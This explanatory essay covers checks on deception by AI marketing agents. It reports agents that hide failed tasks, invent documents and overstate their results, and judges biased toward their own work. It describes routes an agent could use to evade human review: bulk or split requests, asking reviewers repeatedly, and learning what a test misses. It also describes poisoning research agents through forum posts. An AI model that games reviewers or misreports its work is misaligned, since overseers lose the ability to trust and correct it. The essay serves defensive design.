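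One objection to letting the agent refuse is that the principal is accountable for the campaign and may understand it better than the agent does. An agent that overrules people whenever it disagrees would be irritating and often wrong. This is a good reason for the agent to refuse only when the records establish the deception, as with a testimonial that no customer gave. If the doubt is about how readers will interpret an ambiguous phrase, the agent can reasonably accept the decision of a reviewer who has seen the evidence and has no stake in the sale. Refusal also doesn't prevent the deception, since the company can still have a person carry it out.

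### What the message should contain

Hossain and colleagues compared four approval screens that showed the same kinds of request with different amounts of detail. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent builds a file called "report.csv" from the raw invoices and asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name looks harmless, so the request seems fine unless the reviewer knows what went into the file. A marketing agent creates the same problem if it asks to post one friendly forum reply without mentioning the nineteen others.

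| What volunteers saw | Forbidden actions approved | Permitted actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's original restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

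Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. After adjustment, the last screen did 7.9 points better than the full log, but this advantage is uncertain because the plausible range ran from 3.8 points worse to 19.7 points better. The volunteers were also unpaid and had no stake in the outcome, unlike a manager with a launch to deliver.

The design of the last screen follows four principles that suit marketing well. It repeats the user's original restriction word for word, shows the exact action, states the combined effect of that action and the earlier steps, and links each claim to evidence that the reviewer can open. For a marketing agent, the message should also name what the agent doesn't know, offer an alternative, and state what will happen if nobody replies. For example:

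> I need a decision by 5 p.m. on Monday about whether to send this email to 20,000 people on Tuesday. You told me, "Don't mislead anyone about who recommends us." The email says, "Named best budgeting app of 2026 by the Household Finance Institute." Readers will probably think an independent body chose the app, but the company paid the institute $40,000 in March (invoice 118), and the email doesn't mention this. I don't know whether anyone at the company saw or changed the ranking before publication. If the ranking was independent, I suggest adding "We fund the institute" next to the claim. If it wasn't, I suggest removing the claim. If nobody replies, I won't send the email.

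In the message, the agent asks for a fact that someone at the company should have. "Is this email OK?" would be quicker to read, but people would be more likely to say yes without checking. Because the manager who paid for the ranking may want to use it, the agent should also send the message to the compliance officer or an outside reviewer. Approval should cover only this wording and this mailing list, so the agent has to ask again if either changes.

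### Approval without real review

An agent can write a one-sided summary that favors going ahead. It might describe the same email as "partner award announcement, facts checked", which is arguably true but leaves out the $40,000. Requiring every message to include the strongest objection helps, but the agent could choose a weak one. It's safer to take the facts directly from the company's own systems, as in the speaker check.

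Hossain and colleagues' system records what the agent does and ignores the agent's own account of it. In a separate test without human reviewers, it detected 89.2% of 120 violations, so about one in nine would never have reached a reviewer. The system tracks where files come from, but it doesn't assess what readers will believe. A similar system could show who paid for the ranking, but a marketing reviewer would still have to judge the impression the ranking gives.

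An agent could also avoid scrutiny by asking for approval in bulk. It could put one fake customer story in a batch of sixty harmless posts, or send sixty separate requests and wait for the reviewer to start approving them without reading. Turan simulated this as an attack. With a reviewer who begins to tire after 25 requests, a system that escalated 88% of routine actions let a hidden malicious action through 40% of the time after 50 harmless ones. A system that escalated only 26% blocked it until there were about 100 harmless actions. These figures depend on how quickly the reviewer is assumed to tire. A company can reduce the danger by putting the riskiest items first and limiting the number of requests per day. It should also refuse requests for blanket approval, such as "community outreach for October".

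The agent can also split one large action into pieces too small to need a review. If it divides the email to 20,000 people into 200 mailings of 100, the harm to the audience from each mailing is only $150, and the threshold for asking rises from about 0.016% to more than 3%, even though the total harm is the same. The calculation should therefore count everyone the campaign will reach with the same claim.

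Finally, the agent can keep asking until someone agrees. If each reviewer has a 24% chance of approving a deceptive tactic and the agent needs only one yes, asking three reviewers raises the chance of approval to about 56% (1 − 0.758³), and asking five raises it to about 75%. Rewording the request for the same reviewer can have a similar effect. Cho and Sun found a similar pattern when a model revised its answers to difficult questions until a checking model scored them at least 0.90. About 13% of the answers that passed on the first attempt were wrong, compared with 25% of those that passed only after revision.

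A refusal should stand unless the agent presents new evidence or makes a real change to the tactic. Any later request should include the earlier refusals and their reasons, and the company, not the agent, should choose the reviewer. The company can compare requests with the final posts to find refused tactics that reappeared under a different name.

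## Can the agent be trusted to test its own plans?

In the tests described so far, the agent seeking publicity also describes the tactic, gathers the facts about it and decides whether it passes. It may bias any of these steps in its own favour, deliberately or not.

### Checks that never happened

Suppose the budgeting app's agent starts checking a launch email, but the customer database won't open. The agent should report that it couldn't finish the check, but it might instead write "claims verified" and send the email.

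In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how often agents hide this kind of failure from the people they work for. The researchers call this upward deception, after research on employees who keep bad news from their managers, and define it as a final report that overstates what the agent's actions achieved. Agents running on eleven models attempted 200 tasks of five types. They could not complete any of the tasks as requested, and the instructions never encouraged lying.

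| Task | Obstacle | Average share of cases where agents hid the problem | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a question from a file | The file-reading tool was broken | 62.5% | 27.5% to 97.5% |
| Answer a question from a file | The file didn't contain the answer | 76.4% | 55% to 90% |
| Answer a question from a file | The file was unreadable, but a similarly named one was available | 53.6% | 2.5% to 90% |
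| Download a document, then do a second task | There was no download tool | 72.0% | 30% to 97.5% |
| Download a document, then do a second task | The document didn't exist | About 60% | 0% to 82.5% |

In the third row, agents silently used the wrong file. In the download tasks, agents invented the document and saved it under the requested name in 22% of cases when the tool was missing and about 45% when the document didn't exist. A marketing agent could similarly make up a plausible usage log and then find that its claims match the log. The evidence for a check should therefore come from systems the agent can't write to.

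Guo and colleagues told three of the models not to guess or simulate results and to report problems promptly. On the file-reading tasks, concealment fell from 64% to 25% for one model, from 83% to 50% for another and from 78% to 30% for the third. A company relying on such instructions would still get false reports on a quarter to a half of failed checks.

Removing the requirement to answer in a set format, such as multiple choice, also reduced concealment. A test form that offers only "pass" and "fail" may create the same pressure, so it should include a "could not check" option.

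The experiment doesn't show how often checks fail in ordinary work, and GPT-5 judged all the results, including its own. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, but the problem has continued in newer ones. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI now report on false claims of success in the documents they publish about their models. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

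A report can also exaggerate what a real check established. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that coding agents often took a real action and then claimed a broader result than that action supported. A marketing agent might truthfully report that it compared the testimonials with the customer database, but have matched only the names and never checked when those customers started using the app.

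### Reasoning toward the wanted answer

An agent can examine a tactic at length and still be looking for a reason to approve it, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) produced motivated reasoning in a small model, Llama 3 8B Instruct. They trained the model to favour one kind of answer, such as a larger reward later over a smaller one now, and then gave it written principles that required the opposite. As training went on, the model followed the principles less and increasingly twisted them to justify what it had learned to do.

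They then used an untrained copy of the same model to check whether the answers followed the principles. In a growing number of cases, the checker caught a violation when it was shown only the answer but approved the same answer when it was also shown the reasoning. A more capable checker, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, made this error in at most two of about 60 cases.

A marketing agent might lower its estimate of the share of unaware readers by arguing, plausibly but without evidence, that forum readers are experienced and will assume that everyone has something to sell. The checker should judge the message and the records before it reads the agent's argument. It should still read the argument afterwards, because the argument may reveal an intention to mislead, but it should change a flag to a pass only if the argument contains a fact that it can confirm.

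### Models as judges of their own work

A model may judge an action more favourably just because the action appears earlier in its own conversation. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten models on coding and tool-use tasks. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve code that followed a planted malicious instruction when they reviewed it as their own work.

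In a fresh conversation, GPT-5 rated working code above failing code in about 99% of comparisons. This fell to 92% when it rated code it had written in the previous turn, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the code in a single response. Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at 99% when it rated the same code in the same formats. A company that tests a checker only on other models' work could therefore overestimate how well the checker will judge its own work.

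Telling a model in a fresh conversation that it had written the code made little difference, and letting one model reason at greater length didn't consistently help. The simplest remedy is for the agent to judge the tactic and its records in a new conversation.

A new conversation doesn't remove a model's preference for the kind of text it writes. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested twelve models as judges of whether responses met yes-or-no criteria. On coding tests, when a response failed a criterion, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass it if GPT-5 had written it as if an unrelated model had, even though 97% of GPT-5's verdicts were correct overall. On simple writing instructions, only two of the twelve models showed a statistically significant preference for their own responses.

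In medical conversations, self-preference was stronger for criteria that describe a fault and for subjective matters such as communication. This is worrying for these tests because "Would this mislead a reader?" is a question about a fault, and the answer is often subjective.

Self-preference, a model's bias towards its own work, varies by model and by how researchers measure it. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test, found self-preference in most pairings of a judge with a related model. But of the 20 models in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), eight favoured their own work, nine marked it down and three showed almost no bias. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out that a model may also rate its own work highly because that work is better. A company therefore needs to compare its model's verdicts with trusted judgements of the same marketing tactics.

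Hiding the author's identity can help, but *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) argues that it can't remove the bias completely, because a judge will still agree with text that expresses its own opinions. If a model drafts a tactic on the assumption that nobody minds an undisclosed payment, it will probably judge the tactic on the same assumption.

Verdicts can also change from one run to the next. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two older OpenAI models judge each pair of answers 50 times. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the model's usual choice for that pair. The answers were close in quality, so verdicts on clear cases should be more stable. Setting randomness to zero doesn't fully solve this. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro gave inconsistent verdicts on 10 of 50 items over ten identical runs at that setting.

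Rerunning the test until it passes gives an agent the same advantage as asking reviewers until one agrees. The company should fix the number of runs in advance and keep every verdict. A majority vote reduces random variation but not bias. For example, *Reliability without Validity* (2026) notes that a judge that always prefers the first answer will be perfectly consistent.

### Training against the test

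If a company trains an agent by rewarding it for passing a deception test, the agent may learn what the test misses. Suppose a test catches 95% of false claims but only 40% of misleading omissions. If an agent plans 80 tactics with false claims and 20 with misleading omissions, the test misses 4 + 12 = 16 of the 100. Suppose training then shifts the agent to 20 tactics with false claims and 80 with misleading omissions. The same test now misses 1 + 48 = 49, about three times as many, so the agent passes more often even though all 100 tactics are still deceptive.

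This example is hypothetical, and no published study has measured the effect in marketing agents. Howe and Carroll cite related evidence from earlier work, in which models learned to disguise their reasoning after being penalised for its content. In El and Zou's experiment, training for sales raised the share of misleading pitches. Such training could add to the problem by rewarding whichever deceptive tactics the test missed.

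The company should keep a second test, preferably using human judgements, whose results never affect training. If the agent's pass rate rises on the first test while reviewers find just as much deception in what it publishes, the agent has learned to pass the test without becoming more honest.

### Harmless steps in a misleading campaign

Suppose one agent commissions a customer survey, another sends it to the app's most active users, and a third writes in an advert that nine in ten users surveyed would recommend the app. Surveying customers is reasonable, active users are easy to reach, and the figure is accurate. But readers will assume that the survey represents ordinary users, of whom perhaps only four in ten would recommend the app. The agent checking the advert can't tell that it's misleading unless it knows how the second agent chose the sample.

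Splitting can also hide a cumulative effect. If each post in a campaign has an independent 3% chance of misleading a reader, every post is well below a 10% threshold, but someone who reads twelve has about a 31% chance of being misled at least once (1 − 0.97¹²).

An agent may divide a campaign this way to avoid scrutiny, but companies also divide work among agents for efficiency. Either way, the checker should review all the actions that promote the same product to the same people, and judge what someone who sees several of them will believe. The company needs one record of the whole campaign, including work by contractors and other agents. The checker should recheck earlier steps when a new one changes their meaning.

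### When the principal supplies the wrong facts

An agent can test a tactic carefully and still approve deception because its principal gave it false or incomplete facts. Suppose a user writes, "I'm just a fan of this budgeting app. Help me recommend it on a few forums." He does use and like the app, but he doesn't mention that the company pays him $4 for every install. The agent will treat a paid campaign as a volunteer one and see no connection to disclose.

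An agent can lack facts without being dishonest. Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, simulated a market where each AI merchant saw only some of its product's true features. If a merchant added a feature it hadn't been shown, it had no way to check whether that feature was real or invented.

The agent can ask the forum user whether anyone is paying him, giving him anything or counting the results. It can also look for signs that contradict his story. Suppose 10% of self-described fans are actually paid. Suppose also that 60% of paid promoters, but only 5% of real fans, want to include a link that tracks installs. If a self-described fan asks for such a link, the chance that he is paid rises from 10% to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.045), or about 57%. The agent should then ask for an explanation before it writes the recommendation.

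He could still lie. If the agent is unsure, it can give only help that would be honest whether or not he is lying, such as drafting budgeting advice that doesn't mention the app. It shouldn't add "I have no connection to the company" on his word alone, because that could turn a misleading omission into a false statement.

### Taking the verdict away from the agent

The main remedies have different amounts of evidence behind them, and little of it comes from marketing:

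| Remedy | Evidence | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| A separate checker that sees the raw action | Experiments on coding, tool use and problem-solving | May share the agent's blind spots |
| Records that others can inspect | Logs have exposed false reports by coding agents | Don't show what readers will believe |
| Review of whole campaigns | An experiment with human reviewers | Needs a complete record of the steps |
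| A verdict fixed before the expected gain is known | Indirect, from customer-service conversations | The agent may already know the sales goal |
| Random audits | Mostly statistical reasoning | Can easily miss an isolated case |

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models gained little from checking their own solutions and often did better with a checker from another model family. A separate checker should receive the finished post, the account that will publish it and the list of recipients, and it should retrieve the supporting records itself. If it reads only the agent's summary, it will mostly be checking how the agent described the plan.

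**Inspectable records.** *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) points out that an agent writes its own plan and report, while a log records what it did. In *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026), 13 reports by coding agents mentioned a security problem, but three of them falsely denied that planted code had run. Independent logs showed that the code had run 2, 6 and 19 times in those three cases. A marketing company could similarly log its agent's posts, payments and database searches somewhere the agent can't edit.

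The approval-screen experiment described earlier gives some support for testing a campaign as a whole. Volunteers approved the fewest forbidden actions when the screen explained the combined effect of all the steps, though it is uncertain whether this worked better than showing a full log.

In KnownLieBench, some models that had first answered correctly gave a false answer once they had a business objective. This suggests having the agent judge whether a tactic is deceptive before anyone attaches a sales forecast, and revisiting that judgment only if new evidence appears. But the benchmark excluded cases where the first answer was wrong, so it doesn't show how reliable early judgments are. Nobody appears to have tested this order on marketing tactics.

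Random audits are better at revealing a habit of deception than at stopping a single serious case. Suppose auditors examine a random 5% of published tactics and recognise 80% of the deceptive ones they see. Each deceptive tactic then has a 4% chance of detection. The chance of catching at least one is about 34% if the agent publishes ten deceptive tactics (1 − 0.96¹⁰) and about 91% if it publishes sixty. Someone other than the agent should choose the sample, after the agent has completed its records.

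Complaints can help auditors decide where else to look. Yang and colleagues found that under competitive pressure, AI merchants invented features in 63% to 80% of listings despite instructions to be honest. Their simulated platform couldn't check the claims, so it lowered a merchant's rating when the merchant received more complaints than honest sellers normally do. When merchants were also prompted to reconsider their behaviour after their rating fell, they invented much less. But complaints arrive only after someone has been misled, and people who never discover a deception don't complain.

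### A second model with the same blind spots

A separate checker adds less protection than it seems to if it makes the same mistakes as the agent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The number of independent votes they were worth is roughly

*n*ₑ = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*],

where *k* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this gives 2.2 votes. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong about 9% of the time. Human annotators did better on the same measure, with scores of 4.0 to 5.8 across three sets of questions.

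More capable models don't necessarily make more independent mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better. On a general set of comparisons, each model was right 91% to 93% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 98% of the time, but it was right only 93.3% of the time. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, although the models came from three different companies.

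Suppose a marketing agent and a second checker each miss 20% of deceptive tactics, and a tactic goes ahead only if both approve it. If their errors are independent, 4% of deceptive tactics get through. With a correlation of 0.56, about 13% get through (0.2² + 0.56 × 0.2 × 0.8). The second checker still helps, but much less than the company might expect.

Using another company's model may reduce the overlap, but the evidence is mixed. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product data in online shopping, found a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim found almost no difference in overlap between leading models from the same provider and those from different providers.

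They did find that leading models shared few errors with smaller open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download (the correlation between the two groups was 0.07). Adding five of these weaker judges to six leading ones raised majority accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5% on the general comparisons and from 67.3% to 71.3% on a set about safety. But the three-company panel alone did better than the mixed one on the general comparisons, so making different mistakes isn't enough reason for a company to accept a weak checker.

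To measure how often the agent and a checker miss the same deceptive tactics, a company can use a small set of tactics that people have already judged carefully. The set should include deceptive tactics that the company's own agent drafted. The company should run each possible checker on them and count how many both the agent and the checker miss. If two checkers are equally accurate, the better choice is the one that catches more of what the agent misses.

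For some questions, the second check doesn't need a language model. A program that looks up an order number or a payment won't misread the audience as a model might, though it will repeat any error in the database. Human judgements are most useful for questions about what readers will believe, because the answers can't be looked up.

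## What do the tests decide together, and how many errors remain?

An AI marketing agent can combine the speaker check, the claim check and the informed-audience test into one procedure that ends in a decision to proceed, change the tactic, ask or refuse. Together, the three tests catch at least as much deception as the best of them alone, but they also flag a larger number of honest tactics. Combining the tests helps less when they miss the same deceptive tactics.

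### The procedure and its order

Before it starts, the agent gathers every action that promotes the same product to the same people, including work by contractors. It then takes four steps:

1. **Speaker check.** The agent uses records of accounts, orders and payments to establish who is really speaking and what ties them to the company.
2. **Claim check.** It compares every stated and implied claim with the original evidence, and corrects the wording where it can.
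3. **Informed-audience test.** It predicts whether readers would judge the corrected message differently if they knew who sent it and why.
4. **Escalation.** It takes any remaining question to a human who might be able to answer it, if the possible harm justifies the cost of asking.

A flag from any test stops a tactic, but the order of the tests can still affect which tactics get through, because the informed-audience test depends on facts that the speaker check establishes. An agent that ran the informed-audience test first might predict how readers would react to an unpaid fan, and learn only afterwards that the company pays him $4 for every install. The claim check also comes before the informed-audience test, so that the agent doesn't predict reactions to a sentence it is about to delete.

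Starting with records also makes it harder for the agent to talk itself into approving a tactic. By the time the agent asks a human, it should have a specific question and the relevant evidence.

If the agent changes a tactic, it starts again at step 1, because even a new line such as "I work for the company" is a claim about the speaker.

### When disclosure is enough

Disclosure stops a tactic from being deceptive if the audience's only false belief is about the speaker's tie to the seller. It doesn't help if the message would still mislead people who had read the disclosure.

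| Problem | Can disclosure cure it? | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody had the experience described | No | Refuses |
| The company rewards only positive reviews | No | Refuses |
| Sellers pay for places in a "best apps" ranking | No | Refuses |
| The evidence contradicts a claim | No | Corrects or deletes the claim |
| A real speaker has an unexpected tie to the company | Usually | Adds a clear disclosure |
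| A real customer's result is much better than usual | Usually, if it gives typical results | Adds the typical result |
| The format has no room for a disclosure | No | Uses another format |

The FTC's endorsement guides show how a disclosure can work in one place and fail in another. A marketer gives people a free car accessory and $30 to review it, and makes clear that they may criticise it. Each review needs to disclose the payment and the gift. But the reviews may raise the product's average star rating, and someone who looks only at the average won't see the disclosures. If the increase is material, the marketer probably needs another disclosure beside the average.

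For example, if 40 ordinary reviews average 3.6 stars and 60 paid ones average 4.8, the product's displayed rating is 4.3 stars. An agent that checked the reviews one at a time would find nothing wrong.

### How many errors remain

Suppose the agent plans 1,000 actions, of which 30 are deceptive. The speaker check catches 60% of the deceptive actions and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. The claim check catches 50% and wrongly flags 3%, and the informed-audience test catches 50% and wrongly flags 5%. These figures are invented, because nobody has published error rates for the three tests on a real campaign.

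If the tests' errors are independent, a deceptive action passes all three with probability 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.1, so the procedure catches 27 of the 30 deceptive actions and misses three. An honest action passes all three with probability 0.99 × 0.97 × 0.95, about 0.912, so the procedure wrongly flags about 85 of the 970 honest actions. It flags 112 actions in total, and 27 of those flags, roughly one in four, are correct.

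The tests might instead miss the same cases. If the claim check and the informed-audience test catch only actions that the speaker check also catches, they add only false alarms, and the procedure catches 18, the same as the speaker check alone.

Partial overlap is more likely, because all three tests can rely on the same false fact. Suppose the company hides from the agent payments or trial results in six of the 30 cases, and every test wrongly passes those six. To keep the same overall catch rates, the speaker check must catch 75% of the other 24, and the other two tests 62.5% each. If their errors on those 24 are independent, all three will miss about one, for a total of about seven missed cases.

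| How the tests' misses overlap | Deceptive actions caught | Missed | Honest actions flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 27 | 3 | 85 | 24% |
| All three pass the same six, otherwise independent | 23 | 7 | 85 | 21% |
| Complete overlap | 18 | 12 | 85 | 17% |

Every row of the table is calculated as if false alarms were independent. The procedure could also do better than the top row, because the tests detect different things. If every deceptive action that one test missed were easy for another to detect, the procedure could catch all 30.

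A company that wants fewer false alarms might stop an action only if at least two tests flag it. If the tests' errors are independent, this cuts the false alarms from 85 to about two but raises the misses from three to between 13 and 14. Stopping an action on a single flag requires about 93 more reviews and catches between 10 and 11 more deceptive actions. At $5 a review and $500 of damage for each deceptive action, that is clearly worth it, because the company would spend about $470 to prevent more than $5,000 of damage.

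The assumed false-alarm rate for the claim check may be much too low. Hobbs and Hinson's combined checker wrongly flagged about 18% of supported claims. With that checker's error rates and one claim per action, the procedure would catch between 28 and 29 deceptive actions and wrongly flag about 223 honest ones, so only about one flag in nine would be correct.

Human reviewers can also approve deceptive actions that the tests caught. If they did as badly as the volunteers who saw the most effective approval screen, they would approve 24.2% of the 27 caught actions, which is six or seven. With the three that the tests missed, that would let nearly a third of the deceptive actions go ahead. This is another reason for the agent to refuse invented testimonials without asking anyone.

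A company can measure how much the tests overlap by using tactics that people have already judged, as long as it runs every test on each one instead of stopping at the first flag. A small set gives only a rough estimate. If three of 30 deceptive tactics get past every test, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 27%.

### Eight borderline tactics

The verdicts below assume that the budgeting app's agent has complete records and that each tactic is what it appears to be.

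| Tactic | Speaker check | Claim check | Informed-audience test | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking friends to upvote a launch | Flag: friends look like unconnected users | Nothing to check | Flag: a vote can't carry a disclosure | Change |
| Giving all customers a free month and asking for nothing | Pass | Nothing to check | Pass | Proceed |
| Asking for reviews only where customers are happiest | Pass | Flag: the average misrepresents customers | Flag: readers would discount the rating | Change |
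| Publishing a ghostwritten post under the founder's name | Unresolved until she approves it | Unresolved: only she can confirm some details | Pass, if her role is obvious | Ask |
| Having an employee answer on a forum and state the tie | Pass | Pass, if the answer is accurate | Pass | Proceed |
| Sending an AI-written pitch under an employee's name | Unresolved until she approves it | Flag: false personal remarks | Pass, once she stands behind it | Change, then ask |
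| Writing forum posts to influence AI search | Flag, if the posters hide who they are | Depends on the claims | Flag: chatbot users may not see the source | Change or refuse |
| Sending a stranger a labelled AI thank-you email | Pass | Pass | Pass | Don't send, because it is a nuisance |

A vote on a launch site is a small endorsement. Someone deciding whether to try the app may take 60 votes to mean that 60 people came across it and liked it. In their published answers about endorsements, FTC staff call "likes" from nonexistent people, or from people who have never used the product, clearly deceptive. They are less definite about rewarding real users for their likes, partly because likes may not affect what people buy. But they advise advertisers not to encourage endorsements through features that leave no room for a clear disclosure, and a vote button has no room for one.

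Friends' votes matter most when few other people have voted. Eight friends among 400 voters will hardly affect the app's position, but 25 among the first 40 may decide whether anyone else sees it. The agent could instead invite friends to try the app and leave comments that mention the friendship. It also has to check the site's rules on asking for votes. According to Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI*, Reddit cancels close to two million inauthentic votes a day, though the figure doesn't show how many came from friends of people launching something.

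Whether a free sample is harmless depends on who gets it. In one of the FTC's examples, a dog-food maker arranges for a shop to give its existing buyers a coupon for a free bag of a new brand. The maker doesn't ask for reviews, and the buyers have no reason to think it expects them, so a buyer who praises the food online doesn't need to disclose that it was free. In another example, a tool maker sends a woodworking influencer an expensive lathe, hoping for a mention. The influencer should disclose the gift if a significant minority of viewers are probably unaware of it, and the tool maker should ask for the disclosure and check that it appears.

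Giving every user of the budgeting app a free month is like the dog-food coupon, while giving free lifetime subscriptions to the 20 people with the largest personal-finance channels is like the lathe, even if the email asks for nothing. If the agent's planning notes rank the recipients by followers, the agent was expecting publicity. The duty to disclose may weaken over time. FTC staff think viewers probably wouldn't care that someone who still plays a $60 game got it free a year ago, but might well care if the gift were a $50,000 car.

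Asking for reviews only in the region with the happiest customers passes the speaker check, because the reviewers are real, independent customers who say what they think. But FTC staff consider the practice misleading if it substantially skews the results. The average rating is false because readers will take it to represent customers in general. The agent can fix this by inviting every customer, or a random sample, to leave a review.

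As with other ghostwriting, the founder has to agree with the post but doesn't need to have written it. FTC staff see nothing inherently wrong with pre-written posts that truthfully reflect the speaker's opinions and experience. Personal sentences are the difficult ones, because only the founder can confirm a claim like "I started this company after a $35 overdraft fee." Readers of the company's blog will know that she has a stake in the app, but readers of her personal account may not, so a post there should mention her stake.

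An employee who recommends the app on a forum should disclose their job with the company in the reply itself. FTC staff don't consider it enough to name the employer on a profile page, partly because readers may not know what the employer sells. The same rule applies to paid endorsers who criticise a competitor. A reply that only supplies a link someone asked for may not be an endorsement. If the agent writes the replies and no employee reads them, "I work on this app" is false, and the agent should identify itself as the company's AI assistant.

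The pitch to a journalist works much like the founder's post. If the company's head of communications reads the pitch, agrees with it and will answer questions about it, she can sign it even though software wrote it. The agent has to delete lines such as "I loved your article on overdraft fees" unless she read the article and liked it. If she never sees the pitch, her name misleads the journalist about who is responsible for it. If the person named is invented, as Movchan Agency's publicists were, the agent must refuse to sign with that name.

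### Forum posts aimed at AI search

Some marketers write forum posts mainly for software to read. Chatbots and AI search tools draw on public forums when they answer questions, so a recommendation in the right thread can reach people who never visit the forum. Marketers call this generative engine optimisation or AI-engine optimisation, by analogy with search engine optimisation.

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, tested how little text this might take. Deep-research agents run many web searches and write reports that cite sources. For different questions on the same topic, they often retrieve the same few pages that anyone can add to, such as Reddit threads. The researchers added about 13 words to the search result for one such page to promote something of their choice, such as an invented Mexican restaurant near Austin,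 Texas. When the altered result reached one of the three open systems they tested, 38% to 51% of the reports mentioned what it promoted.

Zhang and colleagues altered the results before they reached the agents. For ethical reasons, they posted nothing online and didn't try the attack on commercial systems such as OpenAI's Deep Research. They also didn't measure how long a planted post would survive on a moderated forum. A filter for catching unnatural text would have done more harm than good, because the planted text was more fluent than the genuine posts.

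Reddit moderators say companies are already trying this. In *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, Koebler (2026) reported that moderators of r/biohackers, a forum about supplements and self-experimentation, said sellers of peptides and hormone replacement therapy were secretly promoting their products there to influence AI answers. Peptides are chains of amino acids. People inject some of them to build muscle or slow ageing, and some of those come from a grey market. The moderators banned separate posts on both subjects and moved discussion into weekly threads, which also restricts members who have nothing to sell. One moderator worried that someone would use a product from a disreputable company and get hurt.

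That account relies on the moderators' judgement of who was behind the posts. There is clearer evidence that the service is for sale, because Koebler found a company called RedRover advertising "an army of agents publishing blog content & reddit posts" to win mentions from chatbots. To estimate the possible harm, Zhang and colleagues simulated an attack on 460 questions about supplements, and 46 of the resulting reports recommended a compound that doesn't exist.

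The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026) reports that Reddit's automated systems caught 25,000 "spammy posts and comments" a day in the first quarter of the year. Reddit said the number had grown mostly because its tools had improved. The total also includes spam that isn't aimed at chatbots, so it doesn't show how common chatbot-targeted posts are. Community moderators remove content too, and they made more than 52% of removals in the second half of 2025.

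Removing a post may come too late to keep it out of AI answers. Shanzila Ahmed, whose firm ReachLLM helps brands get cited in those answers, told the reporters that ChatGPT had cited some of its posts within a day of their being posted. Reddit later took some of the same posts down. Ahmed kept publishing more "so that even if it gets removed, there's new content that can get cited." Her firm's customers have also created and moderated their own forums on niche subjects. The speaker check would flag such a forum if it looked like an independent community, because the company running it decides which posts stay up.

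The informed-audience test has to include people who see only a chatbot's answer. Suppose 200 people read a forum post that discloses the company's role, and 5% of them overlook the disclosure. Another 2,000 people get the post's recommendation from a chatbot, and 90% of those answers omit the disclosure. The share of people who don't know the company's role is (10 + 1,800) / 2,200, or about 82%. An agent that tested the post only on forum members would estimate 5%.

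A chatbot's answer may give the post more authority than it had on the forum. Mashable's *AI is fueling Reddit's spam problem* (2026) links to a report that Google's AI mode labels some Reddit and other social media posts as "Expert Advice".

The agent should refuse to post as invented users or as users who appear to have no tie to the company. If an employee wants to answer a real question openly, the agent can disclose the tie in the same sentence as the recommendation ("our budgeting app does this") so that a chatbot is less likely to repeat one without the other. Material written mainly for AI search is better placed on the company's own website, because a chatbot that cites it will point readers to the seller. The agent can then ask several chatbots the relevant questions and check how they describe the source, but it can't control their answers.

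The company may gain less from these posts than the marketers suggest. Axios' *Brands turn to Reddit as AI makes it impossible to ignore* (2025) cites an analysis by the marketing firm Profound in which Reddit's share of ChatGPT's citations fell from 1.8% in June 2025 to 1.2% that October.

### An honest email that nobody wanted

On Christmas Day 2025, the AI Village told its agents to "do random acts of kindness". Claude Opus 4.5 decided to thank well-known programmers, including Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go. *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"* (Willison, 2025) reconstructs what happened from the project's logs. The agent found Pike's address by adding ".patch" to the web address of one of his code contributions, which reveals the author's email. It then wrote six paragraphs praising his work and checked that its sent folder had gone from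 58 messages to 59. In the log entries Willison published, the agent never considers whether Pike would want the email.

Pike was furious. "I can't remember the last time I was this angry," he wrote.

The email wasn't selling anything, but a marketing agent could easily send a similar one. It passes all three tests fairly comfortably. It was signed "Claude Opus 4.5" and "AI Village", linked to the project, and carried a notice that the recipient was dealing with an AI system. Its factual statements concerned well-known work, and Pike's complaint didn't dispute them. He knew an AI had sent the email when he objected to it, so his anger didn't come from discovering a hidden sender.

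The sender's name did confuse some people. Willison saw comments from people outraged that Anthropic would send such emails, although Anthropic had no part in running the experiment. Putting the operator's name first would have helped, but Pike would probably have been just as unhappy.

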